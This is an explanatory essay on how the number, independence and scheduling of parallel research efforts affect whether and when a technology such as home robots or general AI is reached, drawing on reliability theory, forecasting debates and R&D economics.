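# How parallel research efforts and multiple motives affect the chance that a technology is reached

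## What it means for a technology to be reached, and how attempts add up

Most new technologies have several groups working on them at once. Firms, university laboratories and government programmes pursue the same goal by the same technical route or by different ones, and their funders want the result for different reasons. More groups, more routes and more reasons generally make success more likely, but how much more likely depends heavily on how the attempts relate to one another and on which question one is asking.

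Asking whether a technology will be reached can mean asking whether anyone will ever reach it, when, or who will get there first. People often confuse these questions. A government planning for an ageing population cares when care robots will work and hardly cares who makes them, while an investor in one robotics firm cares mostly about which firm succeeds first. The answers can even move in opposite directions, as when a tenth firm enters a field, which brings the expected date forward but makes each of the other nine less likely to be first.

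### A household robot as the example

An *effort* is one group's sustained attempt to build the technology. Many groups are trying to build robots for the home. According to OODA Loop's *1X NEO*, 1X plans to deliver its humanoid, NEO, to the first private customers in the United States by the end of 2026, for at least $20,000 or about $500 a month in rent. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Tuesday Labs, a New York startup, is taking deposits on a two-legged robot for 2028 or later, and that Tesla has begun producing its Optimus robot in Fremont.

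An *approach* is a technical route to the goal. Several efforts may share one, so a list of five firms may contain only two or three approaches. Home robots, for example, need a lot of training data, and firms gather it differently. Sacra's *$5T/year human-shaped Roomba* describes how the humanoid makers 1X and Figure use data from robots that people steer remotely. The startup Sunday, by contrast, has people do chores in gloves that record their movements. The Rundown Robotics reports that Sunday's robot also rolls on wheels instead of walking.

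A *motive* is a distinct reason to pay for a technology. A family wants a robot to fold its laundry, and a manufacturer wants one to work on a production line. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, advertised its newest humanoid with a video of it lifting a car off a trapped person, which appeals to a third kind of buyer.

A technology counts as *reached* when a working version exists that meets a stated standard by a stated date. Many disputes about whether a technology has "arrived" are about the standard. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had not seen before, where a trial counted only if the robot finished the whole task, such as making a bed. In September 2026, Figure therefore met a standard of succeeding more often than not on those tasks, but nobody has met a standard of 99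 successes in 100. A standard also has to specify whether human help is allowed, since *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) notes that the humanoid robot NEO still needs it.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose that n efforts each have a probability p of success by some date, and that they are *independent*: the failure of one says nothing about the chances of the others. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

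1 − (1 − p)^n.

Engineers use the same rule for backup equipment. In the parallel model described in *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, a system fails only if every component fails.

The table applies the rule with p = 20%. The last column is about timing and assumes that each effort has a 5% chance of succeeding each year.

| Efforts | Chance of at least one success | Added by the last effort | Average wait for the first success |
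|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20 points | 20 years |
| 2 | 36% | 16 points | 10 years |
| 5 | 67% | 8 points | 4 years |
| 10 | 89% | 3 points | 2 years |
| 20 | 99% | 0.3 points | 1 year |

Returns diminish because an extra effort makes a difference only if all the others fail, which becomes less likely as their number grows. If each effort independently has probability p of success, the nth adds p(1 − p)^(n−1) to the overall chance, an amount that shrinks more slowly when p is small. Ten efforts with a 1% chance each give a 9.6% chance overall, almost ten times the chance of one. Extra efforts are wasteful mainly where success was already fairly likely.

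The formula assumes that each new group brings its own money and people, and that each group succeeds or fails independently of the others. If ten groups split a budget that used to support one, p falls as n rises. If groups rely on the same method, they tend to fail together, and the true chance is lower than the formula gives.

### How soon the first success comes

For dates the useful quantity is the *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that an event happens given that it has not happened yet. NIST works this out for a part that can break in several ways. The causes of failure run a race, each at its own pace and without regard to the rest, and the rate at which the part fails is the sum of their separate rates. The mathematics is the same if one reads "success" for "failure". With n independent efforts at hazard rate h each, the total rate is nh, the chance that nobody has succeeded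 by time t is e^(−nht), and the expected wait for the first success is

1/(nh).

Each added effort also shortens the expected wait by less than the one before. If each effort has a hazard of 5% a year, the second cuts the expected wait by ten years and the tenth cuts it by less than three months. In this model, an effort's chance of being first is its share of the total hazard, so each of ten equal efforts has one chance in ten.

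Rates add however they vary over time, but the expected wait is 1/(nh) only if h stays constant, which is a strong assumption for research. A group in its first month is less likely to finish than one in its tenth year. Suppose nobody can succeed before six years of unavoidable building and testing. The expected wait becomes 6 + 1/(nh), which is 26 years for one effort, 8 years for ten and 6.4 years for fifty. Past a certain point, more competitors barely shorten the wait, because most of what remains is work that has to happen in sequence.

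### Why "ever" does not mean "soon"

The best-known claim about whether technologies are ever reached is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic ..." will eventually "be obtained".

The conjecture is about capabilities, such as flight, whichever machines provide them. Bostrom accepts that funding decisions speed up some capabilities and delay others, but he claims that the neglected ones come eventually, either by an indirect route or because instruments and general understanding improve until even a tiny effort is enough. He names two ways this could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to develop however long people try, or people might never develop it even though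 they could and research in general continues.

None of this establishes when a technology will be reached. In the hazard model, a constant rate of one in a thousand per year makes eventual success certain, but the average wait is a thousand years. A second effort at the same rate would halve that wait, though success would eventually come even without it.

The condition about effort matters, however. If the total hazard rate starts at 5% a year and halves every decade as funders lose interest, the chance that the technology is ever reached is only about 51%, because the later years add too little to make up for the earlier failures. Whether a single technology is ever reached therefore depends on whether somebody keeps funding it. Bostrom's conjecture avoids this dependence by appealing to science as a whole, since progress elsewhere can make an abandoned problem easy while nobody is working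 on it. That is plausible for broad capabilities such as flight and less so for a narrow product that few people want.

### Any route, or every step

To estimate the probability that a goal will be reached by a given date, some forecasters count the ways it could succeed. Gwern Branwen argues in *Technology Forecasting* that pessimists find the weak step in one version of a technology and declare the goal out of reach, even though engineers can replace the step, skip it or redefine the problem. Most goals are "disjunctive", meaning that they fail only if every route fails. People who said that no machine would fly like a bird were correct, but balloons, propellers and rockets provided other ways to fly. Branwen also cites the Manhattan Project, which pursued several ways of making bomb material at once.

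Branwen also says the opposite, "conjunctive" view is right when a law of physics rules out every route, or when every route passes through one hard step. The essay compares two ways of producing highly optimised human genomes. Repeated embryo selection requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back, and probably only one procedure for this is effective. Writing a genome from scratch can use any of several chemical methods. Branwen bets on writing genomes despite the head start of embryo selection, because if one chemical method stalls, researchers can switch to another.

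The other habit is to list the steps that must all succeed and multiply their probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* for artificial general intelligence that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they took to mean under $25 an hour. They gave 60% to inventing the necessary algorithms, 40% to finding a way for such systems to learn faster than humans, 16% to a low enough running cost, 60% to cheap and capable robots, and 46% to a large enough expansion of chip and power production. Those five multiply to about 1%. The chances of avoiding derailment by regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemics and depression multiply to 38%, which brings the overall estimate to 0.4%. Each figure is supposed to be *conditional*, meaning that it assumes the earlier steps have succeeded.

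Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite Branwen's essay. They compare technology to a foggy forest with boulders on some of its paths. One clear path is enough to cross, but a promising path does not guarantee a crossing within twenty years. Under their framework, transformative AGI is rather likely by 2100, so their pessimism is about how soon it will arrive.

A small example shows how each habit leads to error. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes good hands and reliable autonomy as the hard part of a home robot. Suppose each way of building the hand has a 40% chance of working, and so does each way of writing the software.

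- A forecaster who multiplies gets 16%. If engineers have three independent ways to build each part, each part has a 78% chance and the robot has 61%. The forecaster has mistaken the first design that came to mind for the only one.
- A forecaster who counts three firms with three kinds of software gets 78%. If all three firms need the same hand, and there is only one way to build it, the robot's chance is 31%. A hundred more software firms could not lift it above 40%.

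So it is useful to identify the steps that can be completed in only one way. NIST analyses complicated machines similarly, as chains of necessary parts, some of which have backups.

### Objections to the 2023 estimate

The obvious objection to the 0.4% estimate is that it ignores alternative routes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this and answered that their steps are generic and assume no particular algorithm. They acknowledge only one technical assumption, that the systems will run on semiconductor chips from expensive factories, and they defend it at length. Their reply is fair but only partly answers the objection.

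A better objection from critics is that the steps trade off against one another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and better software can work with clumsier robots. One critic compared the method to claiming that five random quantities have only a 1 in 32 chance of summing to more than their average total, because each must be above its own average. For symmetric quantities, the right answer is about 1 in 2, because high values can offset low ones. Such a problem fits neither the "any route" nor the "every step" model, and making the probabilities conditional doesn't fix this. The running-cost step does combine ranges for software needs and hardware progress, so the objection is weaker there, but chip production and robots remain separate requirements.

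Another objection concerned the 70% chance of avoiding derailment by war. That figure rests largely on the risk to Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, but an earlier step already assumes an enormous expansion of chip production, after which Taiwan might matter much less.

The list also includes five kinds of bad surprise but no good ones. A critic added three events that could put the technology back on schedule, including an international race and a large increase in investment, and gave each a 5% chance. The total probability rose from 0.4% to about 14%. Even at 1% each, it would be above 3%. This seems to be the most damaging criticism, since it overturns the headline estimate without changing any of the ten original numbers.

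Some of the supporting evidence is also out of date. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cited Tesla's Optimus, which was then struggling to shuffle across a room, as a sign of how hard walking is for machines. By July 2026 Vargas treated walking as a solved problem.

Multiplying the probabilities of many stages can make an outcome look too unlikely. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the Republican nomination by multiplying stages. Yudkowsky argues that people set the later probabilities too low because they fail to imagine how different the world would look if the early stages had gone through. Over many steps, a small bias becomes a large one: ten steps at 95% each give 60%, and ten at 85% give 20%. Combining the chances of separate routes can produce the opposite error, as TFD points out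 in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*. Ten independent routes at 2% each give an 18% chance that at least one succeeds, but a forecaster who rates each at 6% gets 46%. TFD adds that people seldom do this calculation openly and instead call the case "disjunctive", which leaves the inflation implicit.

It is unclear whether multiplying the probabilities of separate steps makes forecasts worse in practice. Jeff Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), wanted more examples before condemning the method. niplav (2024) had GPT-4 forecast 100 questions both directly and by multiplying steps. Contrary to niplav's prediction, the multiplied forecasts scored better (−0.206 against −0.439 on a logarithmic scale where zero is perfect). But the direct prompt demanded only a number, while the other let the model reason first, so the gain may have come from the reasoning.

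## When separate groups fail for the same reason

Separate organisations are not always independent in the way the rule 1 − (1 − p)^n requires. Two battery firms may have different owners, staff and laboratories and never communicate, but if both use the same chemistry and it degrades too fast, both will fail.

A *shared obstacle* is a difficulty that makes every effort relying on the same approach or assumption fail. It may be a physical limit or a mistaken theory. Some researchers suspect that a mistaken theory is behind the failure of many Alzheimer's drugs. The damage from a shared obstacle depends on how the efforts are spread across approaches.

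### Ten groups, one approach or several

Suppose ten groups are trying to reach a technology. Each approach is workable with probability 0.5, independently of the other approaches. A group using a workable approach succeeds with probability 0.4, independently of the other groups, and a group using an unworkable one always fails. Each group therefore has a 20% chance of success. If m groups share an approach, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^m).

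| Approaches | Groups on each | Chance of at least one success | Limit with unlimited groups | Independent groups with the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 50% | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5 | 71% | 75% | 5.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 85% | 97% | 8.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 89% | 99.9% | 10 |

In every row, each group has a 20% chance of success, and two groups succeed on average. The rows differ in how much the successes cluster. With a single approach, nobody succeeds about half the time, and about four groups succeed the rest of the time. Someone who only needs the technology to exist gains little from the other three successes.

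Adding groups to a single approach cannot raise the chance above 50%, because 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^n) is below 0.5 for any n. Five groups give a 46% chance. The next five add less than 4 points, and another ninety would add only 0.3 points. If one of the ten groups switched to a second approach, the chance would rise from 50% to 60%.

Adding groups to the same approach means the technology is reached sooner if the approach works, but it makes no difference if the approach is unworkable, because no group will ever succeed with it.

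### The result from software reliability

Engineers ran into this problem with safety-critical software. To protect a reactor or control an aircraft, they sometimes commission two programs from separate teams, hoping that both will rarely fail on the same input. If each program fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, both fail on only one in a million. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that multiplying the failure rates this way is generally wrong, even if the teams work in complete isolation. John Knight and Nancy Leveson soon found the same in an experiment.

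The derivation is short. Let θ(x) be the probability that a team's program fails on input x, so that difficult inputs have a high θ. The teams don't communicate, so on any given input both programs fail with probability θ(x)². Inputs arrive at random, and averaging over them gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Here E means the average over inputs and Var the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. The last step rearranges the definition of variance. (E[θ])² is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. Since a variance is never negative, the true probability is at least as high, and the two are equal only if every input is equally difficult. When one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

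Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an example with five possible inputs. One arrives 99% of the time, and every team's program handles it correctly. The other four are rare, and each causes between 10% and 70% of the programs that teams might write to fail. On average, a single program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.0034% of inputs, but in the example both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as many. Adding a second program therefore removes only about a third of the failures.

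Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or test procedures. Each input then has one difficulty for method A and another for method B, and

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods and negative if inputs hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose that inputs come in two equally common types. Method A fails on 90% of one type and 10% of the other, and method B does the reverse, so each fails on half of all inputs. If two teams' failures were independent, both would fail on 25% of inputs. Two teams using A both fail on 41%, while one team using A and one using B both fail on 9%.

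Such a favourable case is probably rare. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project, and thought it might prove "little more than an interesting mathematical curiosity". Different methods can still help when the covariance is positive, because a smaller covariance means fewer joint failures. Littlewood and Miller proved that when only one program has to work and the methods are otherwise equally good, the best plan uses all the methods and spreads the programs over them as evenly as possible. With five programs and three methods, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one.

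The condition that the methods are equally good matters, because a very different method that seldom works may be worth less than a second attempt with a good one. In the ten-group example, however, moving five groups to a second approach raises the overall chance of success as long as that approach has more than about a 7% chance of being workable. The threshold is this low because taking five groups off a crowded approach reduces its chance of success very little.

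### From software to research programmes

Applying these formulas to research is an analogy. For software, the variance describes real differences between the many inputs a program faces, and engineers can estimate it if they have enough programs to test. A new technology is a single problem, so the variance stands for a forecaster's uncertainty about how hard that problem is, and nobody can measure it by repeating the technology's history.

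The same algebra applies here. In the ten-group example, a group fails with probability 1 if its approach is unworkable and 0.6 if it is workable, which gives an average of 0.8 and a variance of 0.04. Two groups on the same approach therefore both fail with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, compared with 0.64 if they failed independently. Someone who compared the groups two at a time could easily miss this difference of four percentage points, but it grows with the number of groups. All ten fail with probability 50%, compared with 11% under independence.

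The analogy is weaker on communication because both software models assume isolated teams, while research groups read one another's papers and hire one another's staff. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, extended the models to teams that influence each other. They point out that isolation does not remove the blind spots people acquire from similar schooling and the same reference books. Communication can spread a mistake from one team to another, but it can also improve each team's work so much that joint failures become rarer overall. Similarly, a published account of why a method failed could keep other research groups from repeating the error.

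### Revising the odds after a failure

If everyone knew that each group had an independent 20% chance, nine failures would leave the tenth group's chance at 20%. When the difficulty is unknown, each failure also lowers the estimate for the efforts that remain. Take the ten groups on one approach. After one failure, the probability that the approach is workable falls from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5%,

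and the next group's chance falls from 20% to 15%. After three failures it is 7%, and after nine it is 0.4%.

A lack of results is evidence that an approach doesn't work, and it is stronger evidence when many groups are trying. Suppose an approach has a 50% chance of being workable and, if it is, each group has a hazard rate of 5% a year. After six years without success, the probability that the approach is workable falls to 43% if one group was trying and to 5% if ten were.

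Forecasters rarely know figures such as 0.5 and 0.4. They can instead use Pierre-Simon Laplace's *rule of succession*, which assumes that each attempt has the same unknown chance p of success and that, before any attempt, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(n + 2).

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried this rule on artificial general intelligence, counting each year of research since 1956 as one attempt. After 64 failed years up to 2020, the rule gave a 1/66 chance of success in the next year. Davidson considered this too high, because the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% within the first ten. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. If each month counts as an attempt, the chance of success within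 the first ten years rises from 91% to 99%.

Davidson's alternative is to choose the chance of success on the first attempt, 1/N, by looking at comparable projects. This is the "semi-informative prior", a prior being what one believes before the evidence comes in. After n failures, the chance on the next attempt is

1/(N + n/v),

where v sets how firmly one holds to the starting estimate. A higher v means that failures change it more slowly. With v = 1 and a starting chance of 1/300, 64 failed years reduce the chance for the next year to 1/364, a fall of less than a fifth. Under Laplace's rule the same failures reduced it from 1/2 to 1/66. Someone who expected a long search should not be very discouraged when the first decades bring no success.

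The method's weak point is the choice of N. Davidson favoured starting chances between 1/1000 and 1/100 but called the arguments for that range fairly weak. After 64 failures, those chances fall only to 1/1064 and 1/164, so the starting guess still matters far more than the record of failure. In 2021, Davidson combined several versions of the method into an estimate of about 8% by the end of 2036, and other plausible inputs gave estimates from 1% to 18%. The method deliberately ignores direct evidence of how close researchers are, so it is most useful where such evidence is scarce.

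It also assumes the chance stays constant from one attempt to the next, although later attempts build on earlier ones. Davidson compared it with models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In those models, the yearly chance starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades the two kinds of model agreed to within a factor of two, but for a young field the constant-chance model can greatly overestimate the chance.

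Making many attempts helps less when the difficulty of the problem is uncertain. If each attempt were known to have a 1/300 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts would be 96%. Under Davidson's prior, with the same starting chance and v = 1, it is 77%. It is lower because, as Eckhardt and Lee pointed out, a problem that is harder than expected is harder for everyone.

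Drug companies seem to reason this way about their rivals. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) studied drug projects between 1997 and 2014 that were in phase II trials, usually the first major test of whether a drug works. When a rival project using the same technology failed, firms became 23% more likely to abandon their own. If the rival project was also in the same market, the abandonment rate more than doubled. The failure of a rival project in the same market with a different technology had no effect on average, even though it left the remaining firms with less competition.

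Krieger's measurements of what firms did don't show whether the abandoned drugs would have failed. Overreacting to other groups' failures could lower the chance that any group succeeds. If eight of the ten groups on a single approach gave up after watching the first two fail, the overall chance of success would be 32% instead of 50%. Groups on the same approach can't avoid failures caused by a shared obstacle, but they can also give up together because they draw the same conclusion from bad luck.

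### Judging how independent real efforts are

One way to judge whether two efforts could fail for the same reason is to suppose that one has failed, for a known reason, and ask how much the estimate for the other should change. If the founders quarrelled, other firms' prospects stay about the same, but if a material cracked under load, the estimate should fall for every effort that uses that material.

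Separate groups may fail for the same reason because they share theories and methods. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) studied 2,493 published claims about how drugs affect genes, each supported by several papers. They measured how much the papers behind each claim overlapped in authors, methods and cited literature, then checked the claim against a large set of automated experiments. The odds that a claim held up were about six times as high for the most independent sets of authors as for the least independent. The ratio was about the same for methods and slightly lower for cited literature.

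These ratios come from separate analyses and cannot be multiplied together, because teams that share authors also tend to use the same methods and read the same papers. The study also concerns whether published findings are true, not whether anyone can build a machine. But the same scoring could work for research programmes, by listing each one's staff, techniques and key papers and counting the overlaps.

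Climate scientists have gone further and estimated how many independent efforts a collection is worth. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, compared the errors of 24 climate models in reproducing the climate of 1979 to 1999. Even after removing the errors common to the whole collection, they found that the 24 models were worth only about 7.5 to 9 independent ones. Some models came from the same centre or shared code, but the similarities went beyond those cases. One of their two methods amounts to the formula

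effective number = n² / (sum of all squared correlations),

where the sum runs over every pair in both orders and includes each model's correlation of 1 with itself. If all the models are identical the result is 1, and if none of their errors correlate it is n.

This number measures how much information a collection of predictions contains, and it can overstate the chance of success. In the ten-group example, the outcomes of any two groups on a single approach have a correlation of 0.25, so the formula counts the ten as 6.4 independent groups. Their chance of at least one success is only that of 3.1 independent groups, because a single obstacle can stop all ten.

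Data and training can also make the work of rival organisations alike. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined over 350 AI language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models made more similar errors if they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even across companies and architectures. If the same holds for other technologies, competitors may become less independent as they improve.

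The overlap matters for research groups that use such models to decide what to try. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By Pennell and Reichler's formula, those three models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Ten laboratories that each consulted a different model could still make most of the same mistakes.

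The home robot makers 1X and Figure would both have a problem if data from remotely steered robots proved inadequate, while Sunday might not, because it collects data with gloves. But if all three companies bought their motors from the same supplier, a defect in those motors could delay them all.

Groups with nothing technical in common can still depend on the same money. Suppose ten groups pursue independent approaches, and each has a 20% chance of success as long as its funding lasts. If they all rely on one funder who has a 30% chance of withdrawing before any of them finishes, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 89% to 62%. Adding more groups with the same funder could not raise it above 70%.

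## How many approaches a funder should run at once

A ministry or firm with its own research budget can fund several approaches at the same time and keep the best, which is a *parallel strategy*, or try them one after another and stop at the first success, which is a *series strategy*. A parallel strategy usually reaches the technology sooner but costs more, so the choice depends largely on how much a month's delay costs compared with another attempt.

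### A fighter aircraft with several prototypes

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells an example that the economist Richard Nelson published in 1961. An air force wants a new fighter and has several competing designs. Building and flying a prototype of one design costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The prototype proves good with probability 0.4, and finishing the aircraft then takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it proves poor, and finishing it takes $100 million and 50 months. The air force finishes a good design if it has one and a poor one if it doesn't, so it always gets an aircraft, but the cost and date are uncertain.

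If the air force builds k prototypes at once, all of them are poor with probability 0.6^k. The expected cost in millions of dollars is 10k + 50 + 50 × 0.6^k, and the expected time in months is 40 + 30 × 0.6^k.

| Prototypes at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Total if each month costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0m | 58.0 months | $148.0m |
| 2 | $88.0m | 50.8 months | $138.8m |
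| 3 | $90.8m | 46.5 months | $137.3m |
| 4 | $96.5m | 43.9 months | $140.4m |
| 5 | $103.9m | 42.3 months | $146.2m |

The second prototype costs $10 million but saves $12 million on average, because the air force is less likely to end up finishing a poor design. The third saves only $7.2 million in development, but it also saves 4.3 months. If a month is worth $1 million, the third prototype is worth $11.5 million, slightly more than it costs, and the fourth is worth only $6.9 million, so three is the best number. Three remains the best number in the table if a month is worth anywhere between about $650,000 and $2.2 million, so the air force doesn't need a precise figure.

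The result depends much more on the price of a prototype. At $20 million each, even the second would not be worth building. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommended parallel work most clearly where the advance sought is large, nobody knows which alternative is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Firms often run many approaches while each one is cheap, and few once each becomes expensive. In 1934 DuPont made 81 compounds in its search for what became nylon, and took five into further experiments.

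Nelson's figures also assume independent designs, and extra prototypes would save much less if all of them relied on the same untested engine.

### Building one prototype at a time

Scherer objected that Nelson had compared several prototypes at once only with a single prototype, and had left out the series strategy. The air force could build one, drop it if it is poor, and build another. Suppose it allows itself three tries and finishes the third design whatever the test shows. It pays for a second prototype with probability 0.6 and a third with probability 0.36, and it ends up with a poor design with probability 0.216. The expected cost in millions is

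10 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36) + 50 × 0.784 + 100 × 0.216 = 80.4,

and the expected time is 65.7 months. That is cheaper than every row of the table and slower than every row.

In *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, Scherer (1966) estimated that a programme with two approaches would cost $84 million if they were tried in series and $88 million if they were tried at once. With four approaches, the figures were $78.2 million and $96.5 million. The gap widens with more approaches because the funder of a parallel programme pays for every prototype, while a series programme rarely reaches the later ones.

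The reply doesn't overturn Nelson's advice if a month of delay costs $1 million, as Nelson assumed. Three attempts one after another then cost $146.1 million in total, while running all three at once costs $137.3 million. Running them one after another is cheaper in this example only if a month of delay costs less than about $540,000. But the reply does show that two prototypes look both faster and cheaper than one in Nelson's example because of a poor comparison.

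Combining parallel and sequential development does better than either alone. If the air force builds two prototypes at once, and two more only if both are poor, the expected cost is $83.7 million and the expected time is 51.1 months. Valuing each month at $1 million brings the total to $134.8 million. Compared with building only two, this plan saves $4.3 million and takes about nine days longer.

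Bernard Schriever, the general who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, told Scherer in the early 1960s that the quickest way was also the cheapest. This can be true if a programme has large overheads, because its offices and test ranges cost money every month until it ends. In the fighter example, building three prototypes at once would be cheaper as well as faster than building them in sequence if overheads were above $540,000 a month.

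### When every approach might fail

Nelson's air force gets its aircraft whatever it does. For most new technologies the funder may spend everything and get nothing, so the number of approaches also changes the chance that the technology is reached. In Scherer's 1966 model each approach costs M and works with probability p, independently of the others, and one success is enough. By the same rule as for extra efforts, the nth approach is worth funding as long as

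p(1 − p)^(n−1) × B > M,

where B is the value of success.

Suppose each approach costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of reaching the technology. If success is worth $10 million, the funder should pay for four approaches, which gives a 59% chance that at least one succeeds. If success is worth $100 million, the funder should pay for fourteen, which gives a 96% chance. Scherer points out that inventors often capture only part of what society gains from their work. A firm that expected to keep a tenth of a $100 million benefit would stop at four approaches, even though fourteen would be best for society.

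A funder should run more approaches when each is less likely to succeed, up to a point. If success is worth $100 million and each approach costs $1 million, the best number is six when each has a 50% chance, fourteen at 20% and 32 at 5%. At 1% the first approach only breaks even, and below that the funder should run none. In Scherer's own simulations with a 1% chance, a cost of $1,000 per approach and benefits lasting until year 25, no plan made money when success was worth $7,500 a year or less.

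The funder also has to decide how to spread the approaches over time. Suppose each of ten approaches costs $1 million, takes a year and has a 20% chance of success. Every schedule gives the same 89% chance that at least one eventually succeeds.

| Schedule | Expected cost | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| All ten at once | $10.0m | 1.0 years |
| Five, then five more if needed | $6.6m | 1.3 years |
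| One at a time | $4.5m | 4.5 years |

Splitting the work into two rounds saves a third of the money but adds an average delay of four months. Trying the approaches one at a time instead saves another $2.2 million but adds more than three further years. Scherer proved that, in the basic model, each further saving always adds more delay than the last.

Making each round larger than the last is a slightly cheaper way to meet a deadline than running equal rounds. For 60 approaches with a 5% chance of success each, spread over six periods, Scherer found that the cheapest schedule was 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17. The funder saves most of the attempts for later because an early success may make them unnecessary. On average, it pays for 23 approaches instead of 60.

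However, the rising schedule costs only 3.3% less than six rounds of ten, and it is the cheapest only for a funder who wants success by the deadline and gains nothing from finishing early. It also takes longer, averaging 2.9 periods against 2.4 for equal rounds. When Scherer held the average duration fixed, trial calculations favoured a schedule that declined slightly. A funder who loses something with each month of delay should therefore run more projects at the start than later.

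Spreading attempts out over time can also raise the chance that the technology is ever reached, because a funder can afford to plan more attempts if it probably won't need them all. Scherer (2011) calculated this effect for approaches that each cost $1,000 and have a 1% chance of success, where success is worth $25,000 a year. The table gives the most profitable plan for each programme length.

| Years of attempts | Most approaches funded | Chance of success | Average duration |
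|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 66% | 1.0 years |
| 2 | 174 | 83% | 1.4 years |
| 3 | 222 | 89% | 1.7 years |
| 4 | 264 | 93% | 1.9 years |

The one-year plan is still more likely to succeed within the first year, at 66% against 58% for the two-year plan. Extending the plan from one year to two raised profits substantially, and extending it further added little.

In the 1966 simulations, profits depended heavily on how many approaches ran in each period and very little on how many periods the plan covered. A funder can therefore choose a sensible number for this year and decide next year's number after seeing this year's results.

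### Learning from one attempt to the next

The calculations so far assume that the funder learns nothing from a failure. If the funder does learn something, running approaches in sequence becomes more attractive, because parallel projects all start before the lesson is available. Suppose two approaches each have a 20% chance of success, but studying the failure of one would raise the other's chance to 40%. Running both at once gives a 36% chance that at least one succeeds, and running them in sequence gives 52%.

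Learning can also favour parallel work, since teams may exchange ideas or share expensive equipment. Scherer thought this effect was probably weaker than learning over time. He also thought that parallel teams inside one organisation tend to choose the approach its leaders prefer, and called the Air Force's early emphasis on heat sinks, one way of protecting a missile as it re-enters the atmosphere, "a glaring example". A funder who wants different approaches may therefore have to fund different organisations.

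The simplest kind of learning is elimination, where each failed test narrows the search. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (1999), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, worked out the best plan for a designer who knows that exactly one of N candidates is right. Each test costs c, and each round of tests costs d in delay, however many tests it contains. The best number of rounds is the whole-number part of

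1/2 + √(1/4 + 2cN/d),

but never more than N.

With 100 equally likely candidates, $1 million per test and $20 million per round of delay, the formula gives three rounds, of about 53, 34 and 13 tests. The expected total cost is $103 million, against $120 million for testing everything at once and more than $1 billion for testing one at a time. The rounds shrink because delay costs money, which agrees with Scherer's calculations for a fixed average duration.

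Cheaper tests favour parallel work, and faster tests favour work in series. If a test costs $100,000 instead of $1 million, the designer should test all 100 at once. If a round of delay costs $1 million instead of $20 million, the designer should run fourteen rounds. Loch and colleagues saw both effects in industry. New chemistry made tests so cheap that drug companies went from trying five or ten compounds in a round to hundreds or thousands. Car makers got computer simulations that took almost no time, so their engineers could learn from each test before choosing the next.

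This model assumes that a right answer exists and that a test always recognises it. A funder of a new technology often can't be sure of either. If several failures suggest that no candidate will work, the funder may do best to stop, and a series strategy leaves more money unspent at that point than a parallel one.

### When the best result matters

A working home robot can be barely adequate or very good, and a funder may care a lot about the difference. If the funder will use only the best result, further attempts have value even after one has succeeded. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* suggests that it may be worthwhile to develop several complete systems, test them all, and buy the one with the best combination of performance and production cost.

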